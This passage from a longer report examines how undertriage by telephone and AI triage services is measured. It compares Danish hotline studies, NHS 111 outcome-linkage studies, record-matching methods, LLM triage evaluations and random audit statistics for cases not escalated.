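Two studies of the Copenhagen hotline seem to disagree by a factor of about 100. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues matched the hotline's records with those of 112, the Danish emergency number, and with hospital records. A call counted as potentially undertriaged if it met all of these criteria:

1. The caller used the hotline, and staff did not offer a home visit, an appointment at an emergency department or admission to hospital.
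2. The caller rang 112 for an ambulance within two hours of that first contact.
3. The patient then went to hospital by ambulance, and the hospital admitted them.

The search found 939 calls. The researchers removed 612 that concerned psychiatric complaints, matters unrelated to the original physical complaint, or children's febrile seizures, which left 327. The hotline received 937,056 calls in 2014, so the rate was about 0.035%, or one call in 2,900. The published rate is 0.04%.

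The 327 calls may not cover the whole year. The abstract gives the study period as 15 October to 30 November 2014, but the methods section uses those dates only for the recordings the researchers listened to. If the 327 calls came from those 47 days alone, the right denominator would be about 121,000 calls and the rate would be 0.27%.

The sample of recordings suggests that the 327 cover the year. The researchers took matched calls in order from those 47 days until new ones added nothing, and ended with 31 calls about 19 patients. If the 327 were spread over a year, about 42 would fall in 47 days, close to the 31 they used. If all 327 fell within the 47 days, there would have been about seven a day, and the researchers would have had their 31 calls in less than a week.

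Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, used a panel. They drew random calls from November and December 2016 and gave them to 24 physicians with experience of telephone triage. Each call went to one physician, who rated the decision on a seven-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Severe undertriage, with a risk of severe consequences |
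| 2 | Moderate undertriage, with severe consequences unlikely |
| 3 | Mild undertriage: the urgency could have been somewhat higher |
| 4 | Optimal |
| 5 to 7 | Mild, moderate and severe overtriage |

The researchers called undertriage "clinically relevant" if the rating was 1 or 2. For comparison, they included calls that GPs answered at a service in another Danish region.

| Who took the call | Calls | Clinically relevant undertriage | Undertriage including mild cases | Clinically relevant overtriage |
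|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses at 1813 | 430 | 3.7% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Physicians at 1813 | 441 | 6.1% | 17.8% | 8.2% |
| GPs elsewhere | 423 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 4.3% |

At a rate of 3.7%, nearly 35,000 of the 937,056 calls in 2014 would have been undertriaged, instead of 327. The denominator explains little of this gap, since both studies divide by all calls, whatever their disposition. About 40% of the 2014 calls ended in self-care or advice to see a GP, and dividing the 327 by only those calls raises the rate to just 0.09%.

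Most of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Suppose a nurse tells a man with pneumonia to see his GP on Monday. A panel physician may call that moderate undertriage whatever happens next. Record matching counts him only if someone rings 112 within two hours and the hospital admits him. It misses him if he rings 1813 again, if his GP sends him to hospital the next day, or if he dies at home. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues acknowledge these omissions. According to *Characteristics of citizens with repeated calls within 48 hours*, about 4% of calls to the hotline are repeat calls within two days, which would be some 37,000 calls at the 2014 volume. Many were surely harmless, but the two-hour criterion excludes any that did not also lead to an ambulance.

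The panel could also count a patient as undertriaged if they got a clinic appointment but needed an ambulance. The matching criteria exclude that patient because staff had offered an appointment.

Not all of the 327 calls were mistakes, either. In one recording, a woman with a severe headache declined an offer to be seen at the hospital, then rang for an ambulance half an hour later. Another patient stayed in hospital overnight for social reasons. So the number of wrong decisions could be lower than 327.

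The 3.7% has its own weaknesses. It represents 16 calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 6%. Assessors tended to rate their own profession more leniently, and because the panel included no nurses, nurses were the only group that never benefited from this. Graversen and colleagues also excluded calls with language problems, calls from people who were not with the patient, and people who rang seven or more times in two weeks. Some of these callers are probably harder to triage than average. The calls that Gamst-Jensen and colleagues studied include some with language problems and some from people who were not with the patient.

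The panel's figure is a much better measure of how often a nurse at 1813 chose too low an urgency. The 0.035% is the rate of one rare and dramatic sequence of events. Anyone comparing a new automated gatekeeper with the nurses would have to judge both by the same method, because using different methods could make the software look 100 times safer or more dangerous.

### Safe in 97%, 89% or 46% of contacts

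The review by Huibers and colleagues covers research up to March 2010 and gives three averages for how often telephone triage was safe. The average was 97% in ten studies of unselected patients (4,934 contacts) and 89% in five studies of highly urgent patients (1,266 contacts). In ten studies that used simulated patients with high-risk problems, the average was 46%, and individual studies ranged from 9% to 100%.

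The first two figures are compatible, because most callers are not seriously ill. The gap between 89% and 46% is harder to explain. Researchers designed each simulated case to have one right answer, so departures are easy to spot, while experts reviewing a real call may accept a range of decisions. Six of the ten simulation studies took place in emergency departments and urgent care settings, so they may have little bearing on out-of-hours telephone services. Real callers whose urgency nobody recognised are also unlikely to appear in a study of urgent patients, which would make the 89% too favourable.

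One of the ten studies averaged to get the 97% looked only at calls that staff had not forwarded to a physician, and it judged that decision unsafe in half of them. Huibers and colleagues treat this study as an outlier and report that the average rises to 98% without it. But these are the calls in which silent omissions occur. The other studies can include contacts in which a physician did see the patient, which makes the omissions a smaller share of the total.

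The three figures are easy to mix up. The review's own discussion states that about 10% of contacts with real patients were unsafe, which matches the figure for urgent patients (11%) but not the one for unselected patients (3%). *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage* (Vainio, Soininen and colleagues, 2024) likewise states that 10% of all contacts are potentially unsafe. For a service with a million calls a year, the difference between 3% and 10% is 70,000 calls.

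### Who gets undertriaged

Abdominal pain appears in studies of undertriage whichever reference standard researchers use. Among the 327 matched calls in Copenhagen, digestive diseases were the largest group of admission diagnoses (24%), ahead of circulatory (19%) and respiratory diseases (15%). On the Norwegian island, GPs raised the urgency of 7 of the 19 patients with acute abdominal problems (37%), compared with 11% of all patients. In *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, abdominal pain was also the most common complaint among English callers who were potentially undertriaged and later admitted to hospital.

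Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage*, chose callers aged 30 or over with abdominal pain as their high-risk group. The panel found clinically relevant undertriage in 32 of 405 such calls (7.9%) and in 44 of 806 random calls (5.5%), a difference that could be due to chance. Within the high-risk group, undertriage was about twice as likely at night, and nurses at 1813 undertriaged about half as often as GPs at the other service but overtriaged nearly four times as often.

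Abdominal pain is hard to triage because so many illnesses cause it, including some outside the abdomen. In Gamst-Jensen and colleagues' sample, the husband of a 75-year-old woman rang the hotline three times about her abdominal pain, and the service missed her heart attack. When a heart attack feels like stomach trouble, the call-handler asks about the stomach and may then fixate on a harmless explanation. Callers can encourage this. A middle-aged man with severe pain suggested that he was constipated or had eaten too much, but he had a gallstone.

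Better communication alone would probably not solve this. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues scored the 31 recordings on a Dutch scale of communication quality, and 21 were acceptable. However, they listened only to calls that had gone wrong. Without correctly triaged calls for comparison, they could not show how much unusual symptoms raise the risk.

Older people also seem to be at higher risk of undertriage. In the high-risk Danish calls, the undertriage rate was 11.3% for patients aged 60 or over and 6.3% for younger ones, although this difference was not statistically significant. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* examined an app that emergency patients used themselves. Undertriage was again most frequent among those aged 60 or older, at 11.5%, and the risk rose slightly with each year of age. The Norwegian GPs also raised the urgency of older patients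 more often.

Much less is known about other groups. Alamoudi and colleagues found only four studies of automated triage tools with real primary care patients that met their criteria. All the tools were rule-based, and none of the studies compared accuracy between sexes, ethnic groups or income levels. The Danish panel also excluded calls with language problems. There is therefore least evidence about some of the people who might find a gatekeeper hardest to deal with.

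### One set of misses, several rates

Even evaluators who agree on which cases were misses can publish very different undertriage rates. For the 250 people whom the hypothetical gatekeeper misses each month, there are at least three:

| Divide the 250 misses by | Undertriage rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 requests | 0.25% | How common misses are in the whole workload |
| The 60,000 requests not escalated | 0.42% | The false omission rate |
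| The 1,000 people in need | 25% | The share of people in need who are missed (100% minus the sensitivity) |

Dividing by all cases is especially misleading in a test with written scenarios, because researchers can lower the undertriage rate just by adding cases where self-care is the right answer. No gatekeeper can undertriage those cases.

Recent AI papers use different denominators for undertriage. Janiszewski and colleagues report 4% undertriage as a share of all 566 scenarios, and *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* also divides by all cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) counts only emergencies in its main measure, so its headline rate isn't directly comparable with the other two.

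Some papers report enough to calculate both. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* evaluated a program called Personal Health Assistant.

| Tool | Reference standard | Undertriage, all cases | Undertriage, most urgent group |
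|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with prompts (Heerschap and colleagues) | Nurse's recorded level | 13.1% | 67.1% |
| Statistical model with fixed questions (Heerschap and colleagues) | Nurse's recorded level | 29.8% | 85.1% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | Level set in advance | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Level set in advance | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | Level set in advance | 13.3% | 22.0% |
| Personal Health Assistant | Physicians' ratings | 10.9% | 6.9% |

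GPT-5.2's undertriage rate looks tolerable at 13.1% or alarming at 67.1%, depending on how undertriage is counted. For Personal Health Assistant the order reverses, because it undertriaged 56 of 305 non-urgent cases by recommending self-care instead of an appointment, but only 28 of 406 urgent ones. The program failed because its urgent undertriage rate of 6.9% exceeded the 5% limit its developers had set. They could have reported 3.6% by dividing the same 28 misses by all 770 cases.

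The overall figure can also hide a failure to recognise emergencies. *Guideline-as-Oracle* (2026) trained a small language model to do telephone triage for eye problems, using 70 rules compiled from guidance. The model agreed with the reference answer in 74.1% of cases, about as often as GPT-5.5, but the paper reports the share of emergencies recognised separately. In one repeat of the main comparison, with a different program playing the caller, one version of the model recognised 71.4% of emergencies and the other recognised 7.1%.

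The size of an error matters as much as the denominator. When Heerschap and colleagues' GPT-5.2 tool undertriaged level 1 patients, it nearly always put them at level 2, which is still urgent. It was off by two or more levels in only 1.9% of cases. The statistical model put 45.1% of level 1 patients at level 3 or lower. If "escalated" means level 1 or 2, the GPT-5.2 tool rarely fails to escalate the most urgent patients, despite its 67.1% undertriage rate, while the statistical model fails to escalate nearly half of them. *ELICITED* (2026) likewise found that AI models rank differently depending on how many levels an error must span to count.

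Alamoudi and colleagues describe a Finnish study of 877 patients in which a symptom checker undertriaged 151 (17.2%), meaning it assigned them a lower urgency than a nurse did. The Finnish researchers called a result unsafe only if the nurse considered the case urgent and the tool recommended non-urgent care or self-care. This happened with 21 patients, so the tool was counted as "safe" for 97.6%. The researchers reviewed those 21 cases individually and concluded that none of the patients had been put at risk.

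## Linking decisions to later outcomes

When a gatekeeper misses someone, the evidence often exists in another organisation's files. Outcome linkage means joining gatekeeping records to later records, such as hospital admissions and deaths, person by person. It has five steps:

1. The service keeps a record of every decision, including every decision not to escalate, along with details that identify the patient.
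2. Researchers look for the same person in emergency department, hospital and death records.
3. They fix a time window, such as 30 days from the call, and ignore anything that happens later.
4. They choose an outcome to serve as the reference standard, such as death or admission to hospital.
5. They count the people who had that outcome although the gatekeeper did not escalate them.

If the man with stomach pain dies at home four days after getting self-care advice, matching the death register with NHS 111's record of the call would reveal a silent omission, or at least a death worth investigating. The Copenhagen researchers used the same method when they matched hotline calls with ambulance and hospital records, but their window for the ambulance call was only two hours.

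Linkage largely avoids the problem of selective labels, because researchers can look up the outcome whatever the gatekeeper decided.

### NHS 111 callers with suspected COVID-19

In February 2020, NHS England began advising people who thought they had COVID-19 to ring NHS 111 instead of going to a surgery or hospital. Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, followed 40,261 adults who rang the service in Yorkshire and neighbouring areas between 18 March and 29 June 2020.

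The ambulance trust that runs the local NHS 111 service supplied the call records. Fewer than 2% of the records lacked an NHS number, the patient identifier used throughout the English health service, and the trust left these out. NHS Digital, which then managed national health data, traced the callers and added records of their emergency department visits, hospital stays, critical care and deaths. Both organisations removed people who had opted out of sharing their data.

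The researchers judged the first call each person made. A call counted as escalated if it led to an ambulance, advice to go to an emergency department, or a clinical assessment within four hours. The outcome was death or organ support (treatment that takes over from failing lungs, heart or kidneys) within 30 days. To protect privacy, the researchers rounded counts to the nearest five.

| | Died or needed organ support | Did not | Total |
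|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance or urgent assessment | 890 | 15,035 | 15,925 |
| Self-care or non-urgent assessment | 310 | 24,025 | 24,335 |
| Total | 1,200 | 39,060 | 40,260 |

The sensitivity was 890 / 1,200, or 74.2%, so the service missed about one in four of the callers who came to serious harm. The false omission rate was 310 / 24,335, or 1.3%, so only about one in 80 of the callers it did not escalate came to such harm. Escalating the same number of callers at random would have caught about 475 of the 1,200.

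Of the 310 missed people, only 85 had received self-care advice, while 10 were to see a GP non-urgently and 215 were waiting for a further, non-urgent COVID-19 assessment. If that assessment counts as escalation, sensitivity rises to 92%, but the share of callers escalated also rises, from 40% to 66%. Whether it should count depends on how long those 215 people waited and whether anyone reached them before they got worse.

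Sensitivity also depends on the time window. About 320 people had the outcome within three days of calling, and for them sensitivity was 81.4%, or about 60 misses. The other 250 or so missed people died or needed organ support after those three days. COVID-19 can worsen suddenly after a week of mild illness, so some of them may have had nothing alarming to report when they first called. When the researchers judged the last call before the outcome instead of the first, sensitivity rose only to 77.3%, a net gain of about 40 people, so later calls corrected few of the misses.

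About 360 of the 1,200 people had no hospital admission within the 30 days, so a study that relied on admissions alone, without death records, would have missed them. But a death after a phone call is not always a triage error. At least 330 of the 910 people who died within 30 days had a registered cause of death other than COVID-19, and some of those deaths may have been unrelated to the reason for the call.

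In June 2020 the service switched to versions of NHS Pathways that included loss of taste or smell as a sign of COVID-19. Sensitivity rose from 73.2% to 85.7%, but the share of callers escalated also rose, from 38% to 49%, so sensitivity may have improved only because the service escalated more people. Only 98 people in the later period had a serious outcome, and the service missed 14 of them, so the true sensitivity could plausibly have been anywhere from 77% to 92%.

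The linked data also suggested who is more likely to be missed. Among people with a serious outcome, the odds of a miss were about 1.7 times as high for those with diabetes as for those without it, and four times as high for people who rang three or more times as for people who rang once. Part of the difference between repeat and single callers is to be expected, because someone who gets an ambulance after the first call has less reason to ring again. The pattern held when the researchers judged the last call, but that estimate was very uncertain. They could not do the same analysis for ethnicity because it was missing for a third of the people with a serious outcome.

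### An ambulance line with 95% sensitivity

The same team did a parallel study of the region's 999 calls. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) followed 12,653 adults with suspected COVID-19, using the same outcome and 30-day follow-up. In this study, a call counted as escalated if the service sent an ambulance.

| | NHS 111 | 999 |
|---|---|---|
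| Callers who died or needed organ support | 3.0% | 11.1% |
| Callers escalated | 39.6% | 84.2% |
| Sensitivity | 74.2% | 95.0% |
| False omission rate | 1.3% | 3.5% |

The ambulance line has a higher sensitivity, which makes it look safer, but also a higher false omission rate, which makes it look more dangerous. Both figures are correct. Serious illness was nearly four times as common among 999 callers, and although the service escalated most of them, 70 of the 2,000 it did not escalate died or needed organ support.

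The 95% is also high in large part because so many callers got an ambulance. Sending ambulances to 84% of callers at random would have reached 84% of the people in need, so choosing who got one added only 11 percentage points. At NHS 111, triage added about 35 points over random selection. The ambulance line's caution also meant sending ambulances to 4,230 callers, a third of the total, who were not taken to hospital and had no serious outcome afterwards.

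Sending an ambulance to everyone would have reached those 70 people but taken about 2,000 more ambulances, a 19% increase, or about 29 for each person. Marincowitz and colleagues point out that in a survey, most emergency doctors accepted a risk of 1% or less that a patient with chest pain would have a major heart problem after being sent home. By that standard 3.5% is high, but those doctors had examined their patients and could order tests.

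Some of the 70 decisions may not have been mistakes. For a patient near the end of life, care at home may be right even though death is likely. Senior clinicians at the service also reviewed some calls, but the data did not show which ones. Researchers therefore cannot tell how many of the 70 decisions came from the call handler's questions alone and how many a clinician had approved.

### Callers who went to hospital anyway

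Death and organ support are rare, and many missed patients suffer less severe harm. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) instead used emergency department visits within 48 hours, and linked them to 3,631,069 calls about adults from 2013 to 2017. The data came from CUREd, a University of Sheffield database that joins NHS 111, ambulance, emergency department and hospital records from Yorkshire and the Humber.

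About 2.77 million of the calls ended in low-urgency advice, meaning self-care or contact with a GP or another community service. The patient went to an emergency department within 48 hours after 289,748 of these calls (10.5%). Hospitals admitted 106,207 of these patients, equal to 3.8% of all the calls with low-urgency advice.

Hospitals admitted 37% of the patients who came after NHS 111 gave them low-urgency advice, but only 16% of those it had told to go. Most people who get reassuring advice stay at home, and those who go to hospital anyway are likely to be the ones who feel worst or are getting worse, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the service sent the wrong people. An Australian study in the review by Sexton and colleagues found nearly equal admission rates, 37% after non-urgent advice and 38% after advice to seek immediate or prompt care.

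Some of the 106,207 admissions were patients who saw a GP, as NHS 111 had advised, and were then sent to hospital by the GP. The advice worked for these patients, so the total is not a count of misses. CUREd has no records of GP visits, so Lewis and colleagues could not separate these patients from people who ignored the advice. They also could not identify callers who had been told to go to hospital if they got worse.

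Other features of the study make the count too low. It leaves out people who died at home or went straight to a ward. It also links each hospital visit only to the last call before it. If a woman rang at noon and got self-care advice, then rang again at six and got an ambulance, the study counts the second decision as correct and leaves out the earlier miss. The COVID-19 study, which evaluated first calls, would have counted that miss.

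Researchers can use several outcomes to depend less on any one. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* used two signs of potential undertriage after low-urgency advice: a judgment by emergency department staff that the patient needed immediate or very urgent care, and admission to hospital.

### Calls that ended before any advice

Lewis and colleagues' adult study put callers who gave up before receiving a recommendation in the self-care group. A later study from the same database suggests that this mattered a great deal. In *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025) analysed 972,221 calls about children under 16. They found that 109,608 of these calls (11%) were coded "Not recommended to attend other service", which meant that the caller had ended the call before getting a final recommendation,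 although it sounds like a decision to keep the child at home.

Of the children whose parents received self-care advice, 2.7% went to an emergency department within 48 hours, compared with 29% of those whose parents had ended the call early. Combining the two groups gives 17%, close to the 18% reported for self-care in the adult study. Many of the adults who seemed to ignore self-care advice therefore probably never received any, although adults may behave differently.

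The children's study also shows how many admissions a short follow-up window can miss. Hospitals admitted 42,204 children through an emergency department visit within 48 hours of the call. They admitted another 28,436 within seven days by some other route or after a later visit, so the first count covers only 60% of the week's admissions. Some of the additional children will have had a new, unrelated problem.

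Lewis and colleagues used these outcomes to compare advisers. Clinically trained advisers recommended self-care in 31% of their calls, and non-clinical advisers in 0.9%. Yet children who got self-care advice from a clinician had about 30% lower odds of one of the later admissions. This is encouraging evidence that clinicians can keep more children at home without missing more serious illness, but it isn't conclusive, because advisers passed particular calls to clinicians for reasons the data may not contain.

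In 2022, callers to NHS 111 hung up before speaking to anyone in nearly 3.7 million calls, about 18% of the total. Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson (2026), in *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*, studied adults in Bradford who hung up this way between January 2022 and June 2023. Analysts identified about 80% of them by searching records of triaged calls from the 12 months before the abandoned call and the month after it. This method probably works best for people who use NHS 111 often.

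Within 72 hours, 5.8% of the 19,056 callers who had hung up went to an emergency department with a problem that needed its facilities, compared with 18% of 168,609 triaged callers. Those who had hung up also went later, after a median of 10 hours rather than 8. After adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and time of call, Pilbery and colleagues estimated that people who had hung up were about a third as likely to make such a visit at any given moment in the 72 hours.

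People who hang up may be less ill, or some may stay at home with a serious illness because nobody has told them to go to hospital. Among those who did go to the emergency department, 80% needed its facilities, close to the 85% among triaged callers, so most of their problems were not trivial. Data on emergency department visits cannot settle the question, because they don't distinguish sick people who stay at home from healthy ones. The same problem arises in evaluating an automated gatekeeper when people abandon an app's questions halfway through.

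### When treatment changes the outcome

The table for the COVID-19 callers counts everyone who avoided death and organ support as not needing urgent care. Suppose 100 of the escalated callers would have died without prompt treatment. The service was right to escalate them, but the table counts them as needless escalations. Moving them to the correct column would raise the sensitivity to 990 / 1,300, or 76%.

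Suppose instead that 100 people ignored advice to stay at home, went to hospital and recovered because they did. The service was wrong about them, but the table counts them as correct decisions. Counting them as errors would lower sensitivity to 890 / 1,300, or 68%. Linked data alone do not show how large either group was.

Using a diagnosis as the outcome solves part of this problem, since a heart attack that doctors treat in time still appears in the patient's file. Dutch researchers did this for 2,023 people who rang one of nine out-of-hours services about chest discomfort between 2014 and 2016. They asked each patient's GP for the diagnosis rather than using a national database, as GPs' files include letters from hospital specialists. The final diagnosis was an acute coronary syndrome for 227 patients and another life-threatening condition, such as a blood clot in the lung, for 58.

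The researchers had both the urgency that the Netherlands Triage Standard recommended and the urgency the nurse finally chose. The software alone gave high urgency (U1 or U2) to 73% of the seriously ill patients. Nurses overruled it in 13% of all calls, usually to raise the urgency, which increased that figure to 86%. The share of all callers given high urgency also rose, from 60% to 69%. If the researchers had recorded only the final decisions, they would have credited the software with cases that the nurses caught.

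Most of the remaining 41 misses were modest. Thirty-six of these patients got a GP consultation within three hours (U3), and only two got telephone advice alone. A delay of up to three hours is still dangerous for someone with a heart attack.

The researchers could not obtain a diagnosis for another 972 callers, about a third of those they tried to follow. These callers resembled the others in age, symptoms and other recorded characteristics, which makes a large bias less likely. Follow-up also misses illnesses that were never diagnosed. If a man has a mild heart attack at home and never sees a doctor, neither his GP nor any database will have a record of it.

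### Finding the same person twice

Matching is easy if both records contain the patient's NHS number. Mason, Stone and colleagues built the CUREd research platform from 29 million records (*Creating a Real-World Linked Research Platform*, 2022). A valid NHS number was present in 96.3% of NHS 111 calls and at least 98% of emergency department and hospital records, but in only 14.4% of ambulance records.

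For many ambulance records, the team had to calculate how likely two records were to belong to the same person. Each detail that agrees, such as the surname or day of birth, adds to a score:

weight = log₂(m ÷ u)

Here m is the probability that the detail agrees if the records belong to the same person, and u is the probability that it agrees if they belong to different people. Two strangers have the same sex about half the time, so agreement on sex adds only about 1 point. Their birthdays fall on the same day of the month about one time in 30, so agreement on that adds nearly 5. Disagreements subtract points, and the computer accepts a pair whose total passes a threshold. Mason and colleagues tested thresholds on pairs with known NHS numbers and chose one that accepted 98.1% of true pairs and one false pair in 1,000.

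The method works only if the records contain enough detail to match them. The team linked 69.1% of ambulance records for patients taken to hospital, but only 23.9% of records for other patients. These other patients include people the ambulance service advised by phone without sending anyone, the group in which silent omissions occur.

Such a difference can seriously distort the results. Suppose researchers could trace 69.1% of the people the hypothetical gatekeeper escalates and 23.9% of the rest. They would find about 518 of the 750 people it caught and 60 of the 250 it missed, so its sensitivity would appear to be 518 / 578, or 90%, instead of 75%. The Begg–Greenes correction would fix this if the people traced in each group were typical of it. But people who gave a false name or have no fixed address are hard to trace, and they may also be at higher risk.

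False matches cause the opposite error. If one in 1,000 of the 60,000 closed cases were linked to a stranger's death record, this would add 60 spurious misses to the 250 real ones. Twins are especially likely to be mismatched because they often share a sex, date of birth and postcode.

Gaps in the later records can hide misses too. CUREd does not cover hospitals outside the region, and some hospitals within it supplied almost no records for certain periods. If researchers overlook such a gap, they may conclude that nobody came to harm in a month for which they have no data.

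### Privacy and delay

Linkage requires identifiable medical data about people, most of whom never agreed to take part. Asking millions of callers for consent was impractical, and many had died or were too ill to answer. Mason and colleagues obtained a legal exemption from the usual duty of confidentiality, on condition that participating services displayed posters explaining how to opt out. Nobody had opted out by the time the team published. Patients may have accepted the arrangement, or few may have read the posters. A committee that includes members of the public reviews each request to use the data.

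Approvals, data transfers and data cleaning take time. The COVID-19 studies appeared about two years after the calls, and the children's study appeared in October 2025, more than eight years after its last call. By then a developer could have replaced an AI tool's model many times. In 2020, the NHS updated its COVID-19 questions so quickly that Marincowitz and colleagues could not assess each version separately. An operator with permission to link its own records every month could work much faster, though a 30-day window would still delay the first results by at least a month.

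### What an AI gatekeeper must log

Researchers cannot recover details that a service never recorded. The earlier studies suggest a list of what an automated gatekeeper should store for every request:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| NHS number or its equivalent, name, date of birth, sex and home address | Without them, Mason and colleagues could not link most ambulance records that ended without a trip to hospital |
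| Every contact, including abandoned ones, and the point at which it ended | The adult NHS 111 study counted people who gave up as receiving self-care advice |
| The tool's recommendation, the final decision and the name of anyone who reviewed it | The Dutch data separated the software from the nurses, while the 999 data did not identify calls that a clinician had reviewed |
| The advice the patient received, with its time frame and any instruction to return | Researchers could not tell people who ignored advice from people who followed an instruction to go if they got worse |
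| The version of the model, its instructions, settings and threshold | A change in sensitivity may come from an update |
| The patient's own words, answers, photos and any medical records the tool used | An investigator needs them to find out why the tool missed someone |
| The time of each request and decision | The time window starts there |

The operator of a language model should also keep the original output, since running the request again may not reproduce it.

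In the viewpoint article *AI Triage in Primary Care*, Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) call for audit logs, version control and regular rechecking of tools in use. They warn that a tool's performance may decline as its patients and their language change.

### Has anyone done this for an AI triage tool?

No evaluation published in 2025 or 2026 seems to follow patients in this way after a machine-learning or generative tool has triaged them in primary care. In a viewpoint, Alamoudi and colleagues examine the 22 studies in an earlier review of AI triage. Nineteen used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals. The other three concerned primary care but relied on written cases or interviews.

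The same team's systematic review, which covers research up to November 2025, includes four studies of rule-based tools. Alamoudi and colleagues report that none of them assessed adverse events or followed patients over the longer term. The closest any came to linking decisions to outcomes was the 48-hour check on users of the American COVID-19 tool, which found no emergency department visit for 53% of the patients the tool had rated as emergencies. Those patients may not have needed emergency care, or may have needed it and not sought it.

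Other evaluations compare the tool with people. Healthdirect, Australia's health advice service, tested an AI triage system made by Infermedica. According to The Medical Republic's *AI triage works, sending people to the right care, Healthdirect finds*, a nurse also made every triage decision during the evaluation. Comparing the nurse's decisions with the software's can reveal disagreements before a patient comes to harm, but it misses any mistake they share. The University of Manchester team plans to measure how often practice staff and patients agree with new versions of Patchs, which would also miss shared mistakes.

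The NHS already has many of the necessary records, but they are not always in the same place. The Bradford database used for the study of abandoned calls has no patient-level data from NHS 111 online, so the researchers could not check whether people who hung up had used the automated service instead.

English general practices received 8.3 million online requests in October 2025 alone, so the number of patients should not be an obstacle. If 1% of requests need prompt attention and a tool catches about three quarters of them, linking 80,000 requests to later outcomes would identify about 800 people in need. That is enough to estimate the tool's sensitivity to within about three percentage points, provided the matching and the choice of outcome are sound.

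## Random audits of the cases not escalated

A random audit requires only the operator's own records and some staff time, whereas outcome linkage depends on other organisations' records and may take years. The operator draws closed cases at random, and clinicians judge whether the gatekeeper should have escalated each one by reading the record or speaking to the patient. Random selection avoids the bias of unplanned checks, but misses are rare, so an affordable audit finds only a handful.

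### An audit that finds no misses

Suppose clinicians examine 600 of the 60,000 requests that the hypothetical gatekeeper closed last month and find no misses. If a share p of the closed cases are misses, one random case is fine with probability 1 − p, and all of n random cases are fine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

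(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 600 cases the limit is 0.5%, or 300 of the 60,000. With 300 misses a month, the gatekeeper's sensitivity would be 750 / 1,050, or 71%, so a clean audit does not rule out a gatekeeper slightly worse than the one in the example, which misses 250. With 250 misses, an audit of 600 cases would find none of them about 8% of the time. An operator that audited monthly could therefore expect about one clean audit a year, and could publish only that one without saying anything false.

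The rule applies to laboratory tests too. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models sort 300 messages from a medical advice website into self-care, a routine appointment, clinical review within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. They counted an answer as severe undertriage if it was at least two levels too low. Four of the models had a severe undertriage rate of 0.000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.000.

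That interval comes from bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the test results to see how much the rate varies. If the results contain no severe errors, no sample drawn from them will either, so the interval has zero width however small the test is. The 300 messages included only 26 emergencies. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 / 26, or 11.5%, and the exact calculation gives 10.9%, so these models could be sending about one emergency in nine to a routine appointment or self-care.

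Zhou and Li state that the zero does not guarantee safety in use. The four models also put between 9 and 15 of the 26 emergencies one level too low, at which someone with severe chest pain could wait two days. Two researchers, neither of them a clinician, set the correct answers by revising labels from another language model.

### How many cases to audit

Suppose the clinicians audit 2,000 cases and find 8 misses. Each audited case represents 30 unescalated cases, so the best estimate is 240 misses a month. The 95% range runs from 104 misses, at which an audit this size would find 8 or more 2.5% of the time, to 473, at which it would find 8 or fewer 2.5% of the time. That puts the sensitivity between 61% and 88%.

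Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many cases. An audit of 10,000 cases that found 42 misses would put the sensitivity between about 69% and 80%. At ten minutes a case, the review would take about 1,670 hours, or a year's work for one clinician. The operator could spread the work over several months and pool the results, but only if nobody changed the gatekeeper in the meantime.

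Small audits are better at detecting very high miss rates. If the gatekeeper missed 750 people a month, a sensitivity of 50%, an audit of 600 unescalated cases would find seven or eight of them on average, with about a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding none.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If a gatekeeper's scores are any good, most misses will be just below the threshold for escalation. Suppose 200 of the 250 are among the 6,000 closed cases with the highest scores, and the other 50 are among the remaining 54,000. The operator audits 1,000 cases from each group:

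| Group | Closed cases | Audited | Misses found | Each stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 6,000 | 1,000 | 33 | 6 | 198 |
| Lower scores | 54,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 54 | 54 |
| All | 60,000 | 2,000 | 34 | | 252 |

The reweighting is essential because extrapolating directly from 34 misses in 2,000 cases would give an estimate of more than 1,000 misses a month. The reweighted estimate is right on average and about as precise as one from a simple random audit of nearly 4,000 cases.

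*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports such a gain for a classifier that looks for topics in what firms tell a central bank. The study took 60 items from each of ten score bands and reweighted them. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the sensitivity estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for simple random samples. The benefit comes from oversampling the risky cases, and grouping alone may achieve little. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), grouping was no better than random sampling with 100 labels, while choosing cases according to their scores cut the error about eightfold.

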